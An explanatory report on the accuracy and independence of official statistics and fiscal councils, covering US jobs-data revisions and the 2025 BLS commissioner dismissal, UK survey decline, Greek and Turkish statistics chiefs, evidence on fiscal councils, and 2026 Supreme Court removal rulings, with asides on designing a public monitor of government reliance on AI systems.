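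Even with every reply in, the estimate would still have sampling error, because a different random sample of employers would have given a slightly different answer. Bureau of Labor Statistics slides give the standard error of the first estimate, a measure of this chance variation, as 81,687 jobs. About 90 percent of samples would give a result within 1.6 standard errors of the true value, so the margin is roughly 130,000 jobs either way. For the 73,000 jobs reported for July 2025, the range runs from a loss of 57,000 to a gain of 203,000. The range is this wide even though the survey measures total employment much more accurately in percentage terms. The country has nearly 160 million jobs, so an error of 0.1 percent in the total is about 160,000 jobs, more than double the reported gain.

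Each February the BLS compares its jobs estimate for the previous March with unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97 percent of jobs. It then corrects the surrounding months in what it calls a benchmark revision. This fixes errors that late replies cannot, including those in the allowance for new and closed firms, which is based on past patterns and can be wrong when the economy turns suddenly.

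The first figure for July 2023 was a gain of 187,000 jobs. The BLS changed it to 157,000 a month later and to 236,000 the month after that. Two benchmark revisions then brought it to 184,000 and finally 148,000. GAO chose this month as an example because its monthly revision was close to the average for that year.

### The report of 1 August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported a gain of 73,000 jobs for July. It also cut its estimate of May's gain from 144,000 to 19,000 and June's from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. President Trump called the figures rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours.

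The report looked suspicious to people who already distrusted the BLS. The revisions were unusually large, both were downward, and they came out with a weak new figure under a commissioner whom a Democratic president had appointed. In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, former BLS official Michael Horrigan (2025) calculates that June's revision was the largest between a first and second estimate since 2003, excluding the pandemic months. But it ranks only 23rd since 1979, which contradicts a White House adviser's claim that the revisions were the largest since 1968.

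The revisions had ordinary causes. The Congressional Research Service found that nearly half of the revision to the two months came from government employment, mainly in state and local education. Government employers often report late, so the same group could easily lower the estimates for both months. Revisions do not usually lower the estimates. Since 2003, the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs in either direction, and the net average has been an increase of 9,000. GAO found that the BLS met its own target for monthly revisions in fiscal year 2025, which included these two months. The target allows two revisions a year to exceed 0.1 percent of total employment.

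Trump also accused McEntarfer of inflating job numbers to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. He cited as evidence a preliminary benchmark revision that lowered an earlier employment estimate by 818,000, according to a news article reprinted in the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). But the BLS published that revision in August 2024, more than two months before the vote, and an agency trying to help Harris would have had good reason to delay it.

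Suspicion of this kind can favour either party. In 2012, when unemployment fell to 7.8 percent shortly before an election, Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, accused President Obama's White House of manipulating the number. Keith Hall, who had just stepped down as commissioner, replied that nobody could manipulate it without being found out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Unemployment manipulation impossible, says former Labor official*.

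The BLS could have explained the 2025 revisions better. Its announcement, quoted in *Survey Statistics* (2025), attributed them to additional reports from employers and new seasonal factors. That explanation was accurate but would have fitted almost any month. The BLS gave the same two reasons in December 2026, when it lowered the previous two months by 78,000 jobs, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Directive No. 3 calls for a full explanation only when a revision is not routine, so even a large routine revision does not need one.

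An AI monitor would run into this problem as soon as its figures had consequences. Suppose it first estimated that the benefits agency would need 10 months to take its work back from the AI system, then raised the estimate to 14 after late replies came in. If an estimate of 12 months or more triggered a response, the agency would have a reason to call the revision rigged. The monitor could defend the revision more easily if it had published the margin of error and the revision dates before its first estimate, and if it explained each large change on the day it was released.

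### Which rules are binding

The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics do not legally bind governments. The UN's statistical commission first adopted them in 1994, and they did not stop Argentina from publishing false inflation figures for years. They are useful because a statistician under pressure can point to a standard that the government itself has endorsed.

The European Statistics Code of Practice is more detailed, with 16 principles that cover professional independence, sound methods and equal access to new figures. Statistical offices must limit, control and publicise any early access they allow. The code works mainly through self-assessment and reviews by other countries' statisticians, but it is backed by Regulation 223/2009, which is binding in every EU country. Since a 2015 amendment, the regulation has given the heads of national statistical offices sole responsibility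 for the methods, content and timing of European statistics, and has forbidden them to take instructions from governments.

In the United States, a 2018 act of Congress requires statistical agencies to produce objective, accurate and timely figures. A regulation of October 2024 spells out what the agencies must do to comply and how their parent departments must support them. GAO still used it as a standard in June 2026. Most of the detailed protections, such as the release calendar and the limits on early access, are in directives from the Office of Management and Budget. These also bind the agencies, but the office is part of the president's staff and can grant exceptions or rewrite the rules, as it did with the rule on how long officials must wait before commenting. Congress could make the calendar harder to change by putting it into law.

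### Falling response rates

These rules can't make people answer surveys. Between 2015 and 2025, the response rate for the US payroll survey fell from 62 to 42 percent, and the rate for the household survey, which provides the unemployment rate, fell from 87 to 69 percent. GAO's experts mostly saw this as a present or future threat to accuracy. The decline did not cause the monthly revisions, because those come from participating employers that reply late. Employers that never reply are missing from all three estimates.

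Fewer survey replies make an estimate less precise. In April 2025 the BLS relaxed the standard for its household survey, raising the change in the unemployment rate that the survey must be able to detect from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The BLS has also stopped publishing payroll figures for some small industries, including breakfast cereal manufacturing.

Bias is a worse problem, because a larger sample does not remove it. If people with jobs are harder to reach at home, a survey will understate employment unless statisticians correct for the difference. Studies that GAO reviewed found little such bias in the US unemployment rate, but none covered the years after 2021. The BLS can check its payroll estimate against tax records, but nobody keeps a complete register of people looking for work that it could use to check the unemployment rate.

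This bias would especially affect a survey of how easily organisations could give up AI systems. An agency that no longer had the staff to take its work back would have little reason to reply, so the average answer would make giving up AI look easier than it is. A legal duty to respond would help more than stronger job protection for the head of the monitor.

Official statistics can deteriorate badly without political interference, as they did at the ONS. By law the ONS belongs to a body that answers to Parliament and is outside ministers' control. About half of the households approached for its Labour Force Survey, which provides the UK unemployment rate, took part in the early 2010s, but only 17.3 percent did in the third quarter of 2023. In October 2023 the ONS temporarily replaced the usual estimates with ones based on payroll tax and benefit records. It brought the survey back in February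 2024 with a warning about its reliability. The Bank of England, which sets interest rates partly on the state of the labour market, complained that it could not tell how many people were taking part in the economy. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated in 2024 that the survey was missing around 930,000 workers.

The head of the ONS, Ian Diamond, resigned in May 2025, citing his health. In a review published the next month, Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, blamed most of the problems with economic statistics on the office's own planning and decisions. He found that its leaders had favoured new projects over core statistics and had been reluctant to hear bad news. Because the office was independent, ministers could not interfere with the figures, but its managers still did not listen to staff who knew the figures were getting worse.

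The government accepted Devereux's proposal to split Diamond's job, and a separate permanent secretary took over running the office in August 2025. The ONS moved money and staff back to its main economic surveys, hired more interviewers and got more replies. It also planned to replace the Labour Force Survey with a mainly online version, but told users the change might not come until 2027.

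## Does independent monitoring change what governments do?

Economists have tested fiscal councils mainly on budget forecasts, because anyone can later compare a forecast with what happened. Fewer studies examine whether councils lead governments to obey fiscal rules or borrow less. Those outcomes matter more to the public, but a council has less influence over them. Statistical offices are harder to test because nearly every country has one. The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner in August 2025 gave four economists a rare chance to estimate the value of trust in such an office.

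### Forecasts near the 3 percent limit

In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, Frankel and Schreger (2013) compared official budget forecasts with the results in 24 countries, 17 of them European. Most of the European data run from 1999 to 2011. On average, European governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.52 percent of GDP one year ahead, 1.29 percent two years ahead, and 2.4 percent three years ahead. Governments were especially optimistic in booms, when they tended to assume the good years would last.

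Governments also expected deficits to shrink faster than they did. For every extra 1 percent of GDP in the deficit, they forecast an improvement of about 0.47 percent within a year and achieved about 0.17 percent. A finance minister who believes or pretends to believe such a forecast has less reason to raise taxes or cut spending now.

Euro-area governments had a further reason to publish optimistic forecasts. EU rules limit deficits to 3 percent of GDP, and only euro-area countries could be sanctioned for exceeding that limit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a euro-area government forecast a breach two years ahead only once. Yet these governments broke the limit more often than countries outside the euro. Frankel and Schreger found in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2016) that private forecasters did not avoid predicting deficits above 3 percent in those years, so more realistic forecasts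 were possible.

In the 2013 paper, Frankel and Schreger estimated this bias, controlling for the state of the economy, the size of the deficit and events that affected every country in the same year. Among governments whose deficits were already above 3 percent of GDP when they made the forecast, those in the euro area overestimated the next year's balance by 1.8 percent of GDP more than those outside it. For forecasts two years ahead, the difference was 2.2 percent.

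These figures do not isolate the effect of the 3 percent line. When Frankel and Schreger also accounted for the possibility that euro-area governments react differently to large deficits in general, the extra optimism from being over the line fell to 0.2 percent of GDP for the one-year forecast and could easily have been chance. Governments almost never forecast a breach before 2008, which is better evidence that they were adjusting their forecasts to the rule.

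Frankel and Schreger then asked whether governments were less optimistic in countries where an independent body published its own budget forecast. Among euro-area countries over the limit, the bias was smaller in those with such a body, by 2.7 percent of GDP one year ahead and 2.8 percent two years ahead. No EU government at the time was legally required to use the independent forecast, so the effect, if it is real, came from publishing a rival forecast.

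The estimate rests on little data, however. This part of the study covers 15 countries, of which only Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom stayed outside the euro. In those three countries, an independent forecast was associated with more optimism, by about 1 percent of GDP one year ahead. For those with deficits above 3 percent, the two-year result was much larger, and Frankel and Schreger could not explain it. They also had to assume that each independent body's tasks had stayed the same since it opened, because the European Commission's database did not record changes.

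### Accuracy and compliance

A later study, by Beetsma and co-authors (2018), used more countries and a better comparison. It found that EU countries with councils had more accurate budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules, according to *Independent fiscal institutions*, an OECD review of the evidence by Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues (2024). The study covers 27 countries and uses forecasts that governments have sent to the EU since 1999. It compares each country before and after it set up a council, and allows for events common to all countries in a given year.

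Councils had no clear effect on forecasts of economic growth. The results were stronger for forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments). With a council, the typical error in either direction was about 1.1 percent of GDP smaller, a reduction equal to roughly two-thirds of the average error. But this estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Forecasts of the primary balance were also less optimistic on average, by about 0.7 percent of GDP, but the evidence for this was weaker still.

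The researchers suggest that growth and budget forecasts differ because many outsiders forecast growth, but few have the information to forecast the budget. A finance ministry already looks odd if its growth forecast strays far from those of banks, international organisations and research institutes. On the budget, hardly anyone except a council can challenge it. On this reasoning, an AI monitor would add little by publishing another estimate of how many organisations use AI. It would add more by checking how long the benefits agency would need to take its work back, since the agency would otherwise be the only source for that number.

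The study measured compliance as the distance between a rule's limit and the actual result. If a country may run a deficit of 2 percent of GDP and runs one of 3 percent, it misses by 1 percent of GDP. Having a council was associated with an improvement of about 1.1 percent of GDP in compliance with spending and budget balance rules. This result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in some versions of the analysis but not in others. Councils made no visible difference to compliance with debt rules, perhaps because debt depends heavily on past borrowing and on shocks that no government controls.

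The improvement seems to come partly from better forecasts. When the researchers controlled for the error in each budget forecast, they could no longer detect a separate effect of the council. A government that starts with a realistic forecast is less likely to discover halfway through the year that it has broken its own rule.

Attaching consequences to a number can give governments a reason to distort it. In the same data, governments with stronger fiscal rules made more optimistic budget forecasts, presumably because they had more to gain from appearing to comply. The study could not detect creative accounting, such as moving spending to an entity outside the rule, so some of the improvement in compliance may not be real.

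### Do disciplined countries create the councils?

The main objection to this research is that countries that already want honest budgets are more likely to create fiscal councils, and would have had better forecasts and smaller deficits without them. Comparing Denmark with Greece, for example, can't separate any effect of Denmark's council from the other differences between the two countries.

Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that governments which value honest forecasts may be less inclined to bias them and more inclined to set up independent institutions. They do not claim to have solved this problem, and their statistical controls cannot capture how much a government values honesty.

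The same objection applies to *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (Debrun and Kinda, 2014), which presents the first cross-country dataset of fiscal councils among IMF members. It reports that countries with well-designed councils tended to have stronger budgets and better forecasts. The causation could run the other way, because a government with healthy finances has less to fear from a council and may be more willing to create one.

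The 2018 study deals with part of the objection by comparing each country with itself. If one country has always exaggerated its forecasts by 2 percent of GDP and another by 0.5 percent, the method removes that permanent difference and tests whether either country's forecasts improved after it had a council. But if a new finance minister creates a council and also orders the ministry to stop exaggerating, the method will attribute the effects of both decisions to the council. The researchers added measures of each government's ideology and stability, which left the results broadly similar but less certain. They also looked for something that would affect the creation of councils without otherwise affecting budgets, but found nothing suitable.

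EU law offers a way to test this objection. After the debt crisis, the EU required euro-area countries to have independent bodies monitor their fiscal rules, so some governments created councils that they might never have chosen. If those councils also improved forecasts, the objection would be much weaker. The researchers compared them with councils that countries had set up voluntarily, but the groups were too small to give a reliable answer. They used the 2016 edition of the IMF's database. Alonso and colleagues have since updated it and widened its coverage, so a larger test should now be possible.

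Other economists have used "synthetic control", which compares a country that created a council with a combination of countries that didn't, chosen so that their combined past resembles that country's before the council existed. If the country then does better than the combination, the council may be the reason. Some estimates from this method and a before-and-after comparison showed favourable effects on the primary balance, but most did not.

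Case studies can show a council's influence more directly. The Joint Vienna Institute's *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2020), which summarises a talk by the OECD analyst Scherie Nicol, describes how Italy's government revised its budget after the parliamentary budget office refused to endorse its economic forecast. Nicol also credits councils with more accurate forecasts in Canada and better data in Portugal and Scotland. Each case is plausible, but she chose them as successes, and a fair test would also count the times a government went ahead despite a council's objection.

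People who promote councils sometimes leave these doubts out. Under the question "Does it work?", Casey's slides for the OECD list stronger budget balances and greater compliance with fiscal rules, but they don't mention that the studies mostly show correlations. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that councils probably make budget forecasts more realistic, which may in turn improve compliance.

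### The CBO's forecasts and the White House's

Frankel and Schreger also review studies of official forecasts in the United States. In one from 2000, Frendreis and Tatalovich found that US administrations forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than either the CBO or the Federal Reserve. Republican administrations predicted too much inflation, and Democratic administrations predicted too much unemployment.

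The White House kept making forecasting errors even when a more accurate forecaster was also publishing. Auerbach found that the president's Office of Management and Budget tended to overestimate revenue between 1986 and 1993, when the CBO had already been publishing for more than a decade, and then to underestimate it until 1999. McNab and colleagues found bias in the office's one-year forecasts of tax receipts over 1963–2003 and suggest that it may have been deliberate, for example when an administration wanted to cut taxes or increase spending without appearing to worsen the budget.

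Some of the gap between the forecasters comes from their different policy assumptions. The CBO generally assumes that current law continues, while the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's proposals. Private forecasters assume the policies they expect. If the president proposes a tax cut and Congress rejects it, the administration's revenue forecast will be wrong even if its economists were right about the economy.

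Private forecasts can still help legislators spot official forecasts that are too optimistic. Across countries, Frankel and Schreger found that official forecasts of growth and budget balances were generally more optimistic than private ones. When a government was unusually optimistic compared with private forecasters, its forecast was more likely to prove too optimistic. Legislators can compare the two before voting on the budget. The CBO is most useful where private forecasters offer little, especially on the cost of individual bills.

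### What did the 2025 dismissal cost?

Researchers have studied whether fiscal councils change the behavior of the governments they monitor. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) examine how much trust in official figures is worth to the whole economy, using President Trump's dismissal of Erika McEntarfer from the Bureau of Labor Statistics as their test. They first circulated the paper in April 2026, before peer review, and Groshen once held McEntarfer's job.

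A daily index of economic policy uncertainty is based on the share of US newspaper articles that contain terms related to such uncertainty. The index averaged 251.2 in the week of 25–31 July 2025 and 378.0 in the week of 1–7 August, a rise of 126.8 points, or about 50 percent. In a comparison of 482 jobs reports since 1985, only four came with a larger rise.

The dismissal did not cause all of the rise in uncertainty. The jobs report that morning contained the 258,000 reduction in earlier estimates, and large revisions have tended to come with slightly more uncertainty. Adjusting for that pattern leaves a rise of 118.4 points. Seven hours after the report, Adriana Kugler also announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve's board. To separate the dismissal from this and other news, Bloom and colleagues searched Google News for 1–7 August. Of the 253 articles they found that mentioned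 "uncertainty", 47 (18.6 percent) also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS. They therefore attribute the same share of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the dismissal.

The next step converts those points into lost output. An earlier study by Baker, Bloom and Davis estimated that when the monthly index rises by 90 points, industrial production falls by 1.1 percent. Bloom and colleagues scale this down to 22 points and to a single week, and apply it to US GDP of $31,098 billion:

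$31,098 billion × 1.1% × (22 ÷ 90) × (12 ÷ 52) = $19.3 billion

The BLS had a budget of $704 million that year. The loss works out at $27 for each dollar of the budget, which the authors present as about $25. The result depends heavily on how much of the rise they attribute to the dismissal:

| Share of the rise attributed to the dismissal | Index points | Lost GDP | Loss per $1 of BLS budget |
|---|---|---|---|
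| All of it, after adjusting for the job revisions | 118.4 | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| 70 percent, based on how often the news mentioned McEntarfer and Kugler | 83.4 | $73.2 billion | $104 |
| 18.6 percent, based on articles mentioning uncertainty (the authors' choice) | 22.0 | $19.3 billion | $27 |

Bloom and colleagues chose the lowest of the three figures, but it still depends on only 47 articles, each of which adds about $400 million to the estimated loss. Some of the articles may have discussed the weak job figures and mentioned the BLS only as their source.

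In the same week, on the evening of 31 July, President Trump signed an order setting new tariffs on imports from dozens of countries, which took effect on 7 August. Much of the newspaper coverage would therefore have appeared in the second of the two weeks. The paper's preferred method excludes articles about tariffs that mention neither the BLS nor McEntarfer. But an article that covered the tariffs, the job figures and the dismissal would count entirely towards the dismissal.

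A more basic problem is that the index measures newspaper coverage. The dismissal was front-page news, so the index would have risen even if no company had changed its plans. Bloom and colleagues reply that the doubts a story raises can last much longer than its coverage, so a short rise in the index may indicate a lasting problem. That is possible, but two weeks of data cannot show it. Bloom and colleagues also note that markets kept trading on BLS figures and that businesses kept using them.

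The conversion into dollars also tends to overstate the loss. Industrial production covers mainly factories, mines and utilities, and it usually swings more than the economy as a whole, which is mostly services. The GDP figure is annual, so the loss reaches $19.3 billion only if output stays lower for a full year. If output recovered after three months, the loss would be about $4.8 billion, or $7 for each dollar of the BLS budget. The paper gives no margin of error for its final figure.

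The ratio of $25 to $1 compares the damage from losing some trust with the cost of running the whole agency, so it should not be read as a return on spending. Giving the BLS another $1 million would not create $25 million of trust, and the dismissal that caused the damage did not cut its budget. The study still makes it plausible that damaging a trusted statistical office can cost far more than the office itself. Even a tenth of the estimated loss would be more than twice the BLS's annual budget.

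### Is it enough for a monitor to exist?

According to Caldera Sánchez and colleagues, only well-designed fiscal councils are associated with better budget results. They base this on Debrun and Kinda, who found that four features mattered: independence from politics, a visible role in public debate, a mandate to monitor fiscal rules, and a role in producing or assessing official forecasts. Later research by Beetsma and co-authors (2023) links better budget results to highly influential councils that produce or assess economic forecasts.

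Some of these features are hard to create by design. Journalists may ignore a council even if the law gives it the right to publish. Councils may become visible and influential because they do good work, or because their country already cares about public debt. A government therefore cannot learn how to make its council influential just from the finding that influential councils get better results.

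The 2018 study of EU countries tested design more directly. It examined councils' legal independence and the protection of their budgets, rather than just whether a country had a council, but the results did not show which features mattered more. This does not mean the features are useless, since there were too few councils to compare and the IMF's database covers only what the law provides.

Councils' features also tend to occur together. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues found that councils with more tasks usually have more staff, especially if they estimate the cost of policies. If those councils get better results, the reason could be the cost estimates, the larger staff or the political support behind both. Protection from removal and multi-year funding raise the same problem, since a parliament that grants one may well grant the other. No study has yet shown that either would work on its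 own in a country whose government did not want a monitor.

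## What happens to officials who publish unwelcome numbers?

Too few governments have acted against their monitors for researchers to test statistically whether legal protection works, but individual cases show how it can fail. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a weak jobs report. Greek prosecutors pursued their country's former chief statistician for well over a decade because of figures that the European Union had accepted. Turkey's president has repeatedly replaced the head of the country's statistical institute.

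### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

The Senate confirmed McEntarfer as BLS commissioner by 86 votes to 8, for a four-year term that began in January 2024. JD Vance, then a senator and later Trump's vice president, voted for her, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. She had already held senior posts in federal statistical agencies.

On 1 August 2025, hours after the jobs report came out, Trump wrote on social media that he had told his team to fire "this Biden Political Appointee, IMMEDIATELY". He alleged fraud, called the latest revision a "major mistake" and complained that revisions earlier in the year had gone "always to the negative" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump orders firing of government labor data chief*).

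A charge of fraud would call for an investigation, and a charge of repeated errors would call for a review of the bureau's methods. Trump dismissed McEntarfer before either could begin.

No evidence of fraud has appeared since, and the revisions had ordinary causes. Trump had a stronger case about their direction, since several that summer lowered earlier estimates, but Newsday (2026) describes these as evidence that the job market had weakened. By the end of January 2026, the BLS had changed its estimate for July 2025 only from 73,000 jobs to 72,000. The same career staff produced both numbers, so the second is not an independent check, but they had worked without McEntarfer for six months and found almost nothing to correct.

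### A year without a commissioner

Trump first chose E. J. Antoni to replace her. Antoni was chief economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and a critic of the BLS. Economists questioned his qualifications and some Republican senators opposed him, so the White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025. William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy commissioner, ran the bureau in the meantime.

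In January 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. At his hearing in June, he told senators that he had seen no fabricated data. He also promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance and publish the research behind it.

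The Senate confirmed Matsumoto as BLS commissioner on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). A single vote covered dozens of nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Groshen, the former commissioner, welcomed the choice and said it worried her much less than the first one.

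The Senate could not stop Trump from dismissing a commissioner, but he needed its consent for a permanent replacement. Opposition to his nominee from a few senators in his own party was enough to make him look for someone else. Because a career deputy could take over at once, the monthly reports did not have to wait for the politicians to agree.

### What changed in the published figures

The BLS kept publishing unwelcome numbers after McEntarfer was fired. Mutikani found no evidence of manipulation and noted that the bureau reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026, as well as a jump in inflation. Hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the bureau published another jobs report with large downward revisions, this time for May and June. They were the biggest since the revisions that led to McEntarfer's firing.

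The BLS did publish less than before. It collected fewer prices for its inflation figure, ended about 350 producer price indexes, and never published an unemployment rate for October 2025. But shortages of money and staff and a government shutdown caused these losses, and nothing connects them to the dismissal.

The dismissal may have influenced decisions that outsiders cannot detect from the published figures, such as whether to adopt a better method that would show fewer jobs. A dismissal can also do harm without changing any figure. The economic cost that Bloom and colleagues estimated came entirely from lost trust.

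### Greece and Andreas Georgiou

Greece understated its deficits for years before its debt crisis. In 2004 it corrected the deficit for 2003 from 1.7 to 4.6 percent of GDP. In spring 2009 it told the EU to expect a deficit of 3.7 percent that year, and in October a newly elected government raised the estimate to 12.5 percent. Lenders began to doubt that Greece could repay its debts, and by May 2010 it needed a rescue loan.

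Greece replaced its discredited statistical service with the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT). Under international pressure, it appointed Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had worked at the IMF, to run ELSTAT. In November 2010 he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP, up from April's estimate of 13.6 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, published the new figure without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data.

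Most of the hidden deficit was therefore public before Georgiou arrived. His critics still accused him of exaggerating it to justify the spending cuts that lenders demanded. An investigation began in 2011 and grew into several overlapping cases.

The most serious accusation against Georgiou, Greece's former chief statistician, was that he had harmed the state by inflating the deficit. Judges cleared him twice, but Greece's Supreme Court annulled both decisions, the second in May 2018. The American Statistical Association protested the second annulment in *ASA Board Decries Second Annulment of Former Greece Chief Statistician’s Acquittal* (2021). An appeals council cleared him a third time in February 2019, according to the association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021).

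A second case concerned Georgiou's decision to publish the corrected figures without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. The European Statistics Code of Practice gave the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for the content and timing of its releases, to prevent others from bargaining over a figure. A court acquitted him in 2016, but in August 2017 a higher court convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence, according to Gatopoulos's *Former Greek Statistics Chief Convicted for Breach of Duty*. Georgiou had followed the code, but the EU did not make its rule on sole responsibility legally binding until 2015.

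In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial, because its Supreme Court had not explained its refusal to ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the code. Greece challenged that ruling in June and dropped the challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023). Georgiou then won a new hearing. In September 2025 a deputy prosecutor at the Supreme Court conceded that the judges who convicted him had misread the code, and proposed annulling the conviction, according to Xafa's *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), an opinion piece that strongly supports him. In September 2026 Bankingnews' *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court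 had annulled the conviction.

Georgiou also faced criminal and civil claims for slander. A court convicted him in 2017 of "simple slander", which under Greek law can be a true statement that damages someone's reputation. An appeal court upheld that decision in 2021, and the Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in May 2023.

Foreign support for Georgiou did not end the proceedings against him. *EU to issue supportive statement for ex-ELSTAT head Georgiou* (Protothema, August 2016) reported that the EU was about to back him publicly, and in 2018, 46 organisations signed a letter endorsing his work. Greece kept using his corrected figures in its dealings with the EU while its courts tried him.

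Georgiou ran ELSTAT until 2015 and was never dismissed. His convictions came after he had left, so a longer term or stricter rules on removal would not have helped him. He would have needed legal immunity for figures published in good faith and someone to pay his lawyers. The prosecution also gave his successors a reason to be careful, since correcting an old deficit figure had proved far more dangerous than leaving it alone.

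### Turkey's repeated replacements

In January 2022 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replaced Sait Erdal Dinçer as head of the Turkish Statistical Institute. Earlier that month the institute had reported annual inflation of 36.1 percent, the highest in 19 years. Erdoğan gave no reason for the change. Dinçer, who had held the job for less than a year, had told a newspaper that he sat in the office today and someone else would sit there tomorrow. The institute had already changed heads several times in the years before.

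Opposition critics thought Dinçer's figure was much too low. ENAG, an independent group of economists, put inflation for the same year at 82.8 percent. So he may have lost his job for publishing a number that embarrassed the government but was still too low to be credible.

The timing suggests a connection with the inflation report, although no official has confirmed one. When a government often replaces the head of its statistical office, it is harder to identify which figure led to a particular dismissal. The government also doesn't have to order anyone to falsify a number, because it can keep replacing the head until it finds someone cooperative. The dismissals in Turkey alone don't prove that this happened there, but they are good reason to suspect it.

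### How much protection each official had

McEntarfer's term was four years, but the law let the president end it early without even a week's notice and without proving any grounds. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates, had much stronger protection. The law gives governors 14-year terms and allows the president to remove them only "for cause". Trump tried to dismiss Cook on 25 August 2025, citing allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. She was still in office when the Supreme Court ruled on her case ten months later.

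| Official | Protection on paper | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Erika McEntarfer, US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Four-year term, but the president could end it without proving any grounds | Dismissed within hours of a report |
| Andreas Georgiou, ELSTAT | Fixed term, plus sole responsibility for releases under the European code | Stayed until 2015, then convicted for publishing without a board vote |
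| Sait Erdal Dinçer, Turkish Statistical Institute | Little, since the president could replace him by decree | Replaced within a year, without explanation |
| Lisa Cook, US Federal Reserve | 14-year term, with removal only for cause | Kept her post while she challenged the dismissal |

Even a rule requiring advance notice could have slowed McEntarfer's dismissal. The president may remove the director of the US Census Bureau for any reason, but must give Congress the reasons in writing at least 60 days beforehand. A similar rule for the BLS would have given senators and statisticians two months to examine the claim that the figures were false.

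### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases that limit how far Congress can protect such officials. The first concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Trump had dismissed her although the law allowed removal only for cause. The Court had upheld this protection for FTC members in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but it now overruled that decision by six votes to three.

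The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Anyone else in the executive branch who uses that power does so on the president's behalf and must answer to the president, who needs to be able to remove them at will. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in court, so Congress cannot restrict the president's right to remove the people who run the agency.

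The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the framers held a wider range of views than the majority acknowledged. They also asked what would now protect lower-ranking officials and civil servants. The decision formally applies only to the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections that may not survive a challenge.

The second decision favoured Cook by five votes to four. The majority upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the institution's history. The first Congress had created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and the Court treated the Federal Reserve as that bank's successor. The Court also held that before a dismissal takes effect, the president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. Courts can keep a governor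 in office while they examine the case if she meets the usual conditions for a temporary order.

The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to remove Cook. It rejected his lawyers' argument that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence is sufficient, and said cause depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in Slaughter's case.

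### Could Congress protect the head of a statistical agency?

The statute governing McEntarfer's office did not require cause for dismissal, so her firing did not depend on either ruling. The rulings matter if Congress wants to give a future commissioner, or the head of an AI monitor inside the executive branch, protection like Cook's.

The argument for allowing protection from removal depends on what the agency does. The Court declined to define executive power fully, but said that an agency uses that power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The BLS, unlike the FTC, only measures and publishes. It does not license, fine or sue anyone, and employers can refuse to answer its payroll survey.

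The case against protecting the BLS commissioner from removal looks stronger. The BLS sits inside the Department of Labor and has a single head, and in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In Slaughter's case, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). History would not add much support for protection either. Federal marshals, who belonged to the executive branch, conducted the first census in 1790, so statistical offices have no independent ancestor comparable to the early national banks.

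The rulings probably force Congress to choose between giving an AI monitor enforcement power and protecting its head from removal. Suppose the monitor needs to know how long the benefits agency would take to replace its AI system, and the system's supplier refuses to hand over the records. If Congress lets the monitor fine the supplier, the monitor's head will probably lose any protection from removal, because the monitor will be acting against a private party. If the monitor has no such power, the supplier can ignore it. Congress could leave enforcement to another agency, but the president would control how readily that agency helped.

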